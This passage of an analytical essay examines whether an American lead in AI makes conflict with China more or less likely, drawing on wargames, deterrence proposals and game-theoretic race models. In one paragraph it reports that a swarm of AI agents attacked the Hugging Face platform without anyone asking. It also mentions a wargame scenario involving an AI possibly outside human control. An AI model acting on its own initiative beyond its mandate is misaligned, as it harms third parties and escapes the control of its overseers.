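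The result depends heavily on two beliefs. If the attack would only delay the rival, and that delay was worth a fifth as much as stopping the rival, the acceptable chance of nuclear war would fall from 20% to about 2%. If instead leaders saw only a 30% chance that AI would be powerful enough to cause the loss, it would fall to about 4%. With both doubts, the attack would not be worthwhile even with no risk of nuclear war.

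*The Risks of Preventive Attack* concludes that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it first. This fits the numbers above, because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and so has less doubt about L. It may also have better cyber tools and face a smaller rival programme. The finding is also consistent with Powell's model, in which a laggard that catches up can cause a larger power shift than a leader that moves further ahead.

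Some analysts want a clear lead, and a monopoly is the extreme form of one. This finding suggests that a monopoly would be safer if nobody could soon challenge it than if a rival were six months behind.

Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, concludes from the RAND work that governments need to understand how powerful AI could become, but that teaching them this could make a preventive attack more likely. Greater awareness of AI will therefore not automatically make governments more cautious. Keeping leaders ignorant does not seem a reliable solution either, since they could suddenly learn about a rival's progress and panic.

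Mueller also suggests that China might never want to attack, because its leaders might be content for Americans to reach AGI first if they expected to copy the technology and use it better. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy the research they hoped to steal. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason to attack, because it has little chance of competing in AI by other means.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance

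Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power dares attack because the other could destroy it in return. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would endanger its rivals even if it failed, since it might lose control of the system. Its rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and knowing this would lead each state to hold back.

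They believe this arrangement already exists by default because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They propose making it more stable by agreeing in advance how each side would escalate, letting rivals see more of what happens in data centres, and building the data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The threat applies to any country that bids for dominance. The proposal therefore relies on keeping rivals vulnerable to each other, while the opposing view relies on a secure leader.

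Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then writing for RAND, rejected the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mazarr later restated their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not credible. By his account, they also argued that neither country was likely to have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

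A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is harder to carry out than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because the state has to act before the rival gains dominance, on uncertain evidence that the project would lead to it. It may also have to attack again every time the rival rebuilds. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack has little doubt about what has happened.

Retaliating in kind may not deter sabotage either. Mueller says a state losing the AI race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". If the trailing state has one large data centre and the leader has ten, the trailing state would gain relative to the leader if each destroyed the other's capacity. The leader would have to threaten something the attacker values more than its AI sector, which would raise the risk of a wider war.

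Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney were also sceptical in a joint critique. Delaney's later article gives the strongest arguments on both sides. A leader could increase its computing power so gradually that no single step justified an attack. However, an ambiguous threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never responded. A series of small attacks could also reveal where the attacker's limits lay and leave time to negotiate.

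Delaney breaks the proposal down into three claims and puts a rough probability on each, using the case where the United States leads:

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down | 60% |

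Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage restrains the United States in the way Hendrycks and colleagues expect. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China carries out such attacks, and about a 17% chance that it attacks and the United States does not back down. Not all of that 17% would be war, since the attacks might be purely digital and the United States might move its work to better-protected sites. Still, if Delaney's numbers are about right, the proposal would have about a 40% chance of failing once the attacks began.

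The probabilities are personal judgements, and the first depends on how quickly AI improves. Delaney thinks very fast progress could leave China no time to notice, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. A transition lasting months or years would give China a reason to attack and time to do it. On this view, danger does not simply increase with speed, but that is little reassurance if AI develops at the pace most people in the field now expect.

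Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to analyse a similar contest and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, roughly the outcome self-interested states would settle into. Adding the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest less stable. In Root's model, states actually sabotage each other, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will usually be enough. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up and affect everyone, such as the misuse of AI or its spread to more countries.

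### Exercises and real attacks

RAND ran six exercises in 2025 to see how American officials might respond to a sudden Chinese advance in AI. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the scenario, in which players acted as senior White House advisers. They learned that a Chinese AI system was repairing software so fast that American spies were losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the American economy and Taiwan, but the players could not tell whether China, an AI outside human control or someone else was responsible.

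Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use their remaining access before it disappeared, but they also complained that they knew too little about what the system could do. Debs and Monteiro warn about a similar combination, in which poor intelligence makes an attack on the wrong target more likely. The Chinese system was mainly closing security holes, which a country might do purely for defence, but the Americans still saw this as a permanent loss of power.

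Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another role-playing game in which players behaved similarly. The game's developers reported that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used force to stop the leader from deploying a radically powerful AI. In the same games, disrupting the chip supply slowed progress and caused instability but did not stop the race. If that is realistic, an attacker could suffer politically for a strike that gained it only a short delay.

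These exercises are better evidence that officials would consider a preventive attack than that they would order one. RAND now has a game, Breakwater, for studying this decision more directly. According to *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), it is meant partly to find out when competitors would resort to cyberattacks or military force, and how their beliefs about the timing of AI progress affect the risks they take.

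It may also be hard to tell who is behind an attack. Predd and colleagues ran seven games in which China exploited American anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. RAND wrote the Chinese attacks into the scenario, so the games don't show what China would do. But the players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond. An attacker that expected such confusion would have less reason to fear retaliation.

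Iran struck data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, during a war that had begun for other reasons. The strikes are good evidence that a government at war will attack commercial computing sites, but weak evidence that China or the United States would start a war to destroy them, partly because the Gulf states have no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Mueller notes that the two countries might attack each other's AI facilities in a war over Taiwan, even if AI had not caused the war. Delaney adds that such strikes would seem much less extreme once fighting had begun.

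### Whether protection makes an attack less likely

The leader can discourage attacks by making them less likely to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter any new military capabilities an adversary develops. A company could, for example, spread its work across several sites so that the work could continue if one were lost. Mueller points out that such protection burdens companies before any attack occurs, often by making their work less efficient, and that an attacker can target whatever they have left exposed.

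Threatening retaliation avoids some of those costs. Mueller thinks a large missile attack on American data centres would be relatively easy to deter, because China could not hide its responsibility and would risk a nuclear response. A small cyberattack would be harder to deter, since nobody would expect a nuclear war over it. The attacks that are hardest to deter therefore do the least damage, but they could still escalate if the victim answered with a larger attack.

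Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, while Frelinger and Mueller want them to be resilient. If the leader's programme is easy to disrupt, the trailing state can delay it without killing anyone, but it may be tempted to try. If the leader protects its programme well, the trailing state is less likely to attack with the methods it has. But if it still believes that the leader's success would threaten its survival, it must either accept that outcome or use a more destructive weapon.

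## The case that a clear leader makes rivalry safer

A trailing state that cannot catch up, win a war or sabotage its rival may stop competing for first place. People who favour a clear leader hope for that outcome. They can accept that shifts in power are dangerous but argue that the remedy is a lead so wide that nobody expects to reverse it.

### An uncontested first place

Wohlforth thought in 1999 that the American lead was too large for other powers to challenge soon, though many scholars expected them to. A state that has no hope of winning a war or a long rivalry against the leader has little reason to start one, so the contest for first place ends. Weaker states find it easier to side with the leader than to arm against it. The leader can also protect countries that might otherwise arm against their neighbours. Japan, for example, has no nuclear weapons partly because it relies on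 American protection.

A wide gap should also make miscalculation rarer. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two states disagree about which is stronger, and that is hard to dispute when one is far ahead. Wohlforth extends the point to quarrels between other states, because there is little doubt about who will win once the leader takes a side.

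In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100 and war would cost each of them $20, so a state that gives itself a 70% chance of winning expects $50 from fighting. No split can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%. If the true odds are even, they reach that total when each side overrates its chance by 20 percentage points. If one side really has a 95% chance, it can overrate itself by at most five points, so the weaker side would have to believe it had a 40% chance when it really had 5%. Governments do make mistakes that large, but presumably less often than 20-point ones.

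However, a lead only makes it clearer who would win a war, not which quarrels the leader would fight over. When Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he could hardly have thought Iraq was stronger than the United States, but he seems not to have expected Washington to send half a million troops.

### Danger near parity

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), also implies that a clear leader makes war less likely. In this theory, war between great powers is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order has nearly caught up with the leading state. A much weaker challenger would lose, so it puts up with rules it dislikes. Near parity, both sides can reasonably expect to win. The theory contradicts the older idea that equally strong states deter each other, and researchers still argue about which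 fits the data better.

The theory depends on the challenger being dissatisfied. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war, and power transition theorists attribute this to Americans being broadly content with the order Britain led. A leader could therefore keep the peace by staying well ahead or by running an order its rival accepts.

Researchers in this tradition often treat a challenger as near parity once it has about 80% of the leader's power, which they usually measure by the size of the economy. In 2024 China's economy was a little under two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but about 30% larger after adjusting for lower prices in China. At market exchange rates, the United States still has a clear lead that faster progress in AI might protect. With the price adjustment, it has had no lead to protect since China overtook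 it in the 2010s.

Parity is also more dangerous than dominance in Powell's model, but mainly because a state at even odds can still gain a lot of power.

### A lead as time for safety

People who apply this argument to AI add that a lead gives a country time. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would be very hard to make safe in a close race, and that a lead of two months, unlike one of two years, would leave no margin for safety. He also expected a wide lead to bring stability, because rivals that could see they had lost would accept an American offer to share the benefits.

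In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues more directly for slowing down. Amodei had become worried because AI was speeding up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to learn how to make their models behave as intended. A slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to be worth studying for this purpose. On this view, a leading country would waste its lead by slowing down too early.

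*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese developers. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible" and would protect it by withholding advanced chips from China and preventing unauthorised distillation.

If the follower keeps its old pace, a leader that slows down can delay its own progress by only as much as its original lead before the follower catches up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and halves its speed. The follower gains half a month every month and draws level after 14 months. The leader has made seven months of progress in that time, so it has gained seven extra months. It would have gained the same seven months by stopping completely. The American lead in AI models averages about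 seven months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

But the follower might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. It estimates that they would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American work. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and half of the follower's progress comes from following it. If the leader halves its speed, the follower drops to three-quarters of its old pace and needs 28 months to catch up. At full speed, the leader would have made the same progress in 14 months, so it gains 14 extra months.

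The leader might also be able to regain lost ground. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, lower than the Institute for Progress's estimate of sixteen to one, but still considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which Parrack thinks might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If so, it could give up its lead in models to improve safety and security, and still keep pace with China using only part of its chips.

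If the leader uses up its whole lead on a delay, the two states will be level again just as AI is becoming most powerful, which should worry anyone who thinks parity is dangerous. To gain extra time and still stay clearly ahead, a country needs a lead much longer than its planned delay.

A government with a lead may also refuse to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This supports Rendall and colleagues' doubt about whether Washington would care enough about safety to use a lead for it.

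### How large a lead each argument needs

All four arguments favour a leader, but they make quite different assumptions about the lead.

| Argument | Size of the lead | How long it has to last | What the leader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wohlforth | Far ahead in every main element of power | Decades | Stay involved in other regions' security |
| Power transition theory | Rival well below about 80% of the leader's power | As long as the rival is dissatisfied | Stay ahead, or make the order acceptable to the rival |
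| Aschenbrenner | Closer to two years in AI than two months | Through the intelligence explosion | Spend part of the lead on safety, then offer rivals a deal |
| Amodei | As large as possible, and at least as long as the planned delay | Until safety work catches up | Slow down and use the time for safety research |

Wohlforth had in mind a far larger lead than the present American lead in AI models. *Unrest Assured* reports that around 2010 the United States accounted for close to half of the world's military spending, and that its spending on defence research and development alone equalled 80% of China's total military spending. In *American Primacy in Perspective*, Brooks and Wohlforth describe a unipolar world as one in which no other great power can sustain a focused rivalry with the United States. China can probably sustain such a rivalry now, at least in AI.

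The kind of lead also matters, since the country with the best models may not be the one that uses AI most widely. *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange about American dominance, includes the argument that a country mainly needs enough equipment that is "good enough". China already makes a lot of it, so America's technological lead might not decide a war between them. If that is right, a lead in AI models could be long enough to help with safety but not large enough to end the rivalry.

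### Wars with only one great power

The years after the Cold War are the best modern test of Wohlforth's argument. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro finds that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59% of the time. From 1816 to 1945, great powers spent an average of 18% of their years at war, and from 1946 to 1989, the two superpowers spent 16% of theirs at war.

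Monteiro thinks the lead helped cause these wars. During the Cold War, a small state that felt threatened by one superpower could seek protection from the other. When there is only one great power, a small state that feels threatened by it has no other protector, so the small state may build up its own weapons, and the leader may go to war to stop it. A small state may also misjudge how much change the leader will tolerate. If the leader instead withdraws from world affairs, wars between other states become more likely.

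The contrast depends partly on how Monteiro counts. His rates are averages per great power, and there were between five and eight great powers at any time before 1945. Dividing the same wars by calendar years instead produces a different ranking.

| Period | Number of great powers | Wars involving a great power | Wars per year for each great power | Wars per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | 5 to 8 | 33 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
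| 1946–1989 | 2 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1990–2011 | 1 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Wars involving a great power were most frequent per calendar year before 1945. Their yearly rate was also more than twice as high under one great power as under two, but those periods had only three and four wars, so chance could explain much of the difference.

All four wars since 1990 were against much weaker opponents: Iraq twice, Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and Afghanistan. They are good evidence that a dominant state will fight countries that cannot seriously hurt it, but poor evidence of how it would behave towards China or Russia. A world with several small wars and no great-power war could be much safer than one with fewer wars and a real chance of a nuclear exchange.

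Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that a unipolar world cannot have a great-power war, but this is partly a matter of definition. If China became strong enough to fight the United States as an equal, the world would no longer be unipolar, so the war would not contradict their claim. Monteiro deliberately leaves out how one kind of world turns into another, which matters most for a race in AI.

Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, claims only that unipolarity is more peaceful than the alternatives, since nobody expects any system of independent states to be free of war. By most measures other than Monteiro's, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one, he thought the world after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern system of states began in the seventeenth century. He called Monteiro's figures a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Long campaigns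 against insurgents in those two countries accounted for well over 90% of the casualties and costs of American wars in that period. Wohlforth thinks American dominance permitted those campaigns but did not make them necessary.

Wohlforth's reply is persuasive about great powers, although he wrote it before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started the largest war in Europe since 1945. The Cold War is a harder problem for his argument, because the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war for more than 40 years even though neither had a commanding lead. Nuclear weapons could explain the peace in both periods.

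Wohlforth also accepts Monteiro's criticism that his original argument was incomplete. A large American advantage does not by itself explain why other major powers rarely fight each other. That peace also depends on the United States choosing to keep providing security in important regions.

### Getting ahead and being ahead

The United States became the only great power because its rival collapsed. Wohlforth wrote, "Two states measured up in 1990. One is gone." Soviet leaders accepted their country's decline without starting a war, even though they had thousands of nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that one state can become dominant peacefully. But those weapons also protected the Soviet Union from invasion, and its leaders had no reason to think the United States was about to make the weapons useless.

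A lead based on superintelligence could arise very differently, with one state surging ahead while its rival is still strong. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". That comparison is unlikely to reassure leaders in Moscow and Beijing, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991.

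Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

Supporters of a lead could reply that the United States is already ahead and does not need to surge further. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. This is a fair description of chips and models, but China can still destroy American cities, so the United States is ahead but not dominant. If AI made the United States too strong for any rival to resist, China would lose a great deal of power even though the leader had not changed.

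### If superintelligence would be decisive

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons for a rival to attack. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and will act to protect their own survival. If both assumptions are true, China should see an American project as a threat to its existence and may try to stop it by force.

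They consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find problems with all of them. China might not yet understand how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would lose its main reason to race. The United States might try to hide its progress, but its data centres would be hard to conceal. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough that it did not need to attack, but that would require a very close race, with almost no time for safety.

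This last possibility is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a lead wide enough to allow time for safety also leaves the rival little hope of winning. Better security could stop Chinese spies from erasing the lead by stealing American research, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman also think only a very sudden leap could give one state a decisive advantage, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But a sudden leap would also leave the leader little time to learn how to control the new system. Even a large lead in capability over China might therefore amount to only a few weeks, which is not much time for safety research.

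They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, so even weak trust would be enough for a state to hold back.

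That result depends heavily on the value assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it saw at least an even chance that its rival would too. At 10 or more, it would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect the winner to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Someone who thinks a careful leader could avoid those dangers would set the value much higher, and could accept the rest of their reasoning while still wanting to race.

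Real governments may not share the assumptions, either. If the United States and China both doubted that superintelligence would be decisive, they would not have this reason to attack, but they also would not expect an AI lead to settle the rivalry. If only China doubted it, the United States might get far ahead before China reacted. Contrary to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could still have a reason to race, because it might want the advantage for itself or expect China to start racing later. The present situation may be close to this, since Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. But one dramatic breakthrough could change Chinese leaders' minds, and they would discover the threat when they were already far behind.

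The most dangerous mismatch might be the reverse, where China believed superintelligence would be decisive and the United States did not. American officials could see the work as ordinary commerce and feel no need to reassure China, even while China was preparing to attack.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strongest against people who want to race because they expect the winner to dominate. It is weaker against people who want a lead of a year or two to give developers time to be careful, since such a lead need not threaten anyone's survival. But a rival may be unable to tell which kind of lead it faces, or whether a short lead will turn into dominance.

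### Whether a leader can promise restraint

A rival might accept a dominant state if it trusted that state not to abuse its position. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could earn that trust through what they call restraint, a commitment not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made that easy. They present restraint as being in America's own interest because it could prevent a very destructive war.

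They adapt Fearon's work on signalling to show why such a commitment is difficult. Suppose the leader might be either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. An aggressive leader keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it, m, is at least as large as the gain from crushing its rival, V. A public promise creates such a penalty because breaking it would damage the government's reputation.

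A costly gesture made in advance has no such effect. Once the leader has spent m, an aggressive government gets V − m by crushing its rival and −m by holding back, so it still gains V by breaking its word. It would willingly make the gesture if that kept its rival from attacking before it was strong enough to crush that rival. A rival likewise learns little about a government's intentions from its promise, because an aggressive government would make the same one.

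A larger lead makes the problem worse, because V rises as the leader becomes more powerful, while most penalties shrink. American voters might not even want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A larger lead strengthens Wohlforth's argument, but it also makes the leader's promises harder to believe.

The rival does not need to be certain that the leader will show restraint, though. In this model, it loses c if it fights now and a larger amount L if the leader later crushes it, so it does better to wait if it thinks the chance of being crushed is less than c/L. If c is a quarter of L, the leader has to persuade its rival that the chance is below 25%. Patell and Guest therefore think a promise of restraint could work while China still doubted that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, but would be very hard to make credible if China were certain of it.

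They suggest combining several measures, each probably too weak alone. American developers could train their systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could tighten its control over covert action and the use of force. However, Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, so a promise that relied on Congress to enforce it might fail.

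A more unusual suggestion is to place many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Chips would be better collateral than money because they would probably become more valuable as AI improved. But the United States might still be able to take the chips back by force, and it would have to give up some control over the resource that currently keeps it ahead.

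The leader could instead try to make abuse impossible, for example by building weapons that work only in response to an attack. Rivals would then have to be sure that the leader had no other weapons and no secret AI systems without the same limits. Even an AI that refused to help with an attack might invent something that people could use in one, or help build a successor that did not refuse. Patell and Guest acknowledge that their most ambitious proposals need new technology and are far from anything Washington would accept today.

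Beijing's suspicion of American motives is already a practical obstacle. After Amodei called for a slowdown while also proposing that the United States stay ahead, China's state-run *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

After 1991 the United States did not have to solve this problem, because its strongest rivals could protect themselves well enough to feel fairly sure of surviving without trusting American promises. Monteiro counts China, Russia and even North Korea among the states with a plausible chance of avoiding defeat against an all-out American attack. By that reasoning, the safest lead would be wide enough to discourage a rival from competing for first place but would leave its second-strike capability intact. A government might find it hard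 to stop there, because the research that keeps it ahead could also produce the means to disarm its rival.

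## How haste raises the risk of accidents and mistaken escalation

Haste can cause a disaster even when neither government wants a war. A developer may skip a safety test to stay ahead of its rival, or an officer may act on a false warning because there seems to be no time to check it. Deterrence does little to prevent such mistakes, because it influences deliberate decisions about whether to start a war.

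### A race in which precautions cost time

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Precautions make a team's AI safer but slow the team down. The model uses these symbols:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ.
- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
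- e is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the follower can draw level by cutting its own precautions to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore gambles if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To stay in front, the leader has to keep its precautions down to Δ/e, so the chance of disaster is:

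1 − Δ/e

The risk is zero once the lead is at least as large as e.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk of disaster if e = 0.25 | Risk if e = 0.5 | Risk if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

In this version, neither a longer lead nor less hostility ever raises the risk. Two evenly matched teams keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until neither takes any.

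In this model, the size of a lead matters only relative to the time that precautions take. If complete precautions would add a year to development, the risk of disaster at maximum enmity would be 42% with America's average lead of seven months (Δ = 0.58), 83% with a two-month lead, and zero with a lead of a year or more. This fits Aschenbrenner's contrast between a two-month and a two-year lead.

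The percentages are not forecasts, partly because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose the risk with no precautions were only 10%. The seven-month leader would then run a risk of about 4%, whether e was 0.5 or 1. In the original model, the risk at e = 0.5 was zero, because fear of disaster kept the follower from taking the risk needed to win. With less to fear, the follower would cut every precaution if that let it win, so the leader could take only as many precautions as its lead allowed.

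### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. If no team knows even its own capability, cutting its precautions, s, by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected benefit is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, which is the added risk of disaster, ε, multiplied by the team's 1/n chance of winning anyway. The benefit and loss balance when s = µ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so more capable teams take more precautions.

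The table shows the overall risk when µ is 1, which means that giving up all precautions is worth as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

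Ignorance is the safest condition in every column. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams in 2013 were close to that condition, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. Developers now have benchmarks and a good idea of how much their systems will improve with more computing power, so the realistic choice is between the last two rows.

Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities depends on how much skill matters. With moderate enmity and µ at 1, sharing information lowers the risk. But if µ is 10, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners, two bitter rivals run a risk of about 1% when each knows only its own capability and 10% when both know everything. The risk is higher with shared information because teams then cut corners whenever they are close in capability, whereas a team that knows only its own capability does so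 only if it is weak, and the winner is careless only if both teams are weak.

The visibility that keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's model could make two closely matched developers less careful, which complicates the case for openness.

### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, is less reassuring about leads. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. The laggard can still win if its attempt works.

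A one-period simplification shows when the laggard would take that chance. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits, and losing is e times as bad as a disaster. An attempt with its limited knowledge has a 9% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster, and otherwise changes nothing. Since either a win or a disaster would take the place of defeat, the attempt reduces the expected harm from defeat by 0.2e, but it adds an expected harm of 0.11 from disaster. The laggard therefore gambles if e is 0.8, when the reduction is 0.16, and waits if e is 0.4, when the reduction is 0.08.

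If the laggard catches up, it can deploy equally powerful technology with a much better understanding of the dangers. In one numerical example, the risk of disaster from an attempt falls from 11% to 1%. A tie can therefore be safer than a gap when the states are very hostile and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. When hostility is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners, the laggard holds back and the gap is safer.

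A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful. If the leader expects its rival to try something dangerous, it has a reason to deploy early and end the race before that happens. The lead then doesn't give it the time for safety that Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope for.

The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how a race ends. In the Armstrong model, the leader knows exactly how far it must cut its precautions to keep the follower from winning. Luck plays a larger part in the Stafford model, so a state that is behind always has some chance of winning, and the leader cannot rule out that it will gamble. AI development probably has some of this uncertainty, since a new method can work much better than its inventors expected.

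China's models follow American ones closely, so it looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. Whether it would gamble depends on how badly its leaders would take an American victory (e). If they expected to copy the technology, as Mueller suggests they might, e would be low and the American lead would reduce the risk. The lead could increase the risk if they expected permanent subordination.

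Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low hostility, both states deploy their most powerful versions as soon as they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, the laggard waits and neither state ever deploys its most powerful version. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the total risk. Larger cuts would still help, and safety research is more likely to help when hostility is high, because the states would deploy anyway.

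A national lead does not give any one company the same lead, either. Suppose the best Chinese developer is seven months behind the best American one, but another American developer is only one month behind. If complete precautions take a year, the leading company's advantage in the Armstrong model is 0.08. American companies presumably mind losing to each other less than losing to China, but even with e at 0.2, the leading company could take only about 42% of the precautions, however far behind the Chinese developer was.

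### Why both sides may race when racing gains them nothing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams are racing. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to race. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to come first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

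Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is worthwhile if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.3, so the benefit is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both accelerate, each has the same even chance as before, but the added danger lowers its expected value from 7 to 6.

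If c is 2, neither country wants to accelerate first. But if one of them expects the other to accelerate, it will face the shared danger anyway, so it might as well accelerate too. Mistrust is then enough to start a race that both would have preferred to avoid.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments agree about the danger. In the same example, suppose instead that Washington thinks c is 1 and Beijing thinks it is 2. One optimistic government is then enough to make both accelerate, since Washington sees a net benefit and Beijing follows because Washington has accelerated.

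The model also assumes that the countries start level. Suppose instead that one of them would come first 95% of the time, and that accelerating raised the follower's chance only from 5% to 10%. The follower would then gain 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, which is less than a c of 1, so it would have no reason to start a race. As in the Armstrong model, a lead helps if cutting corners can do little to change who wins.

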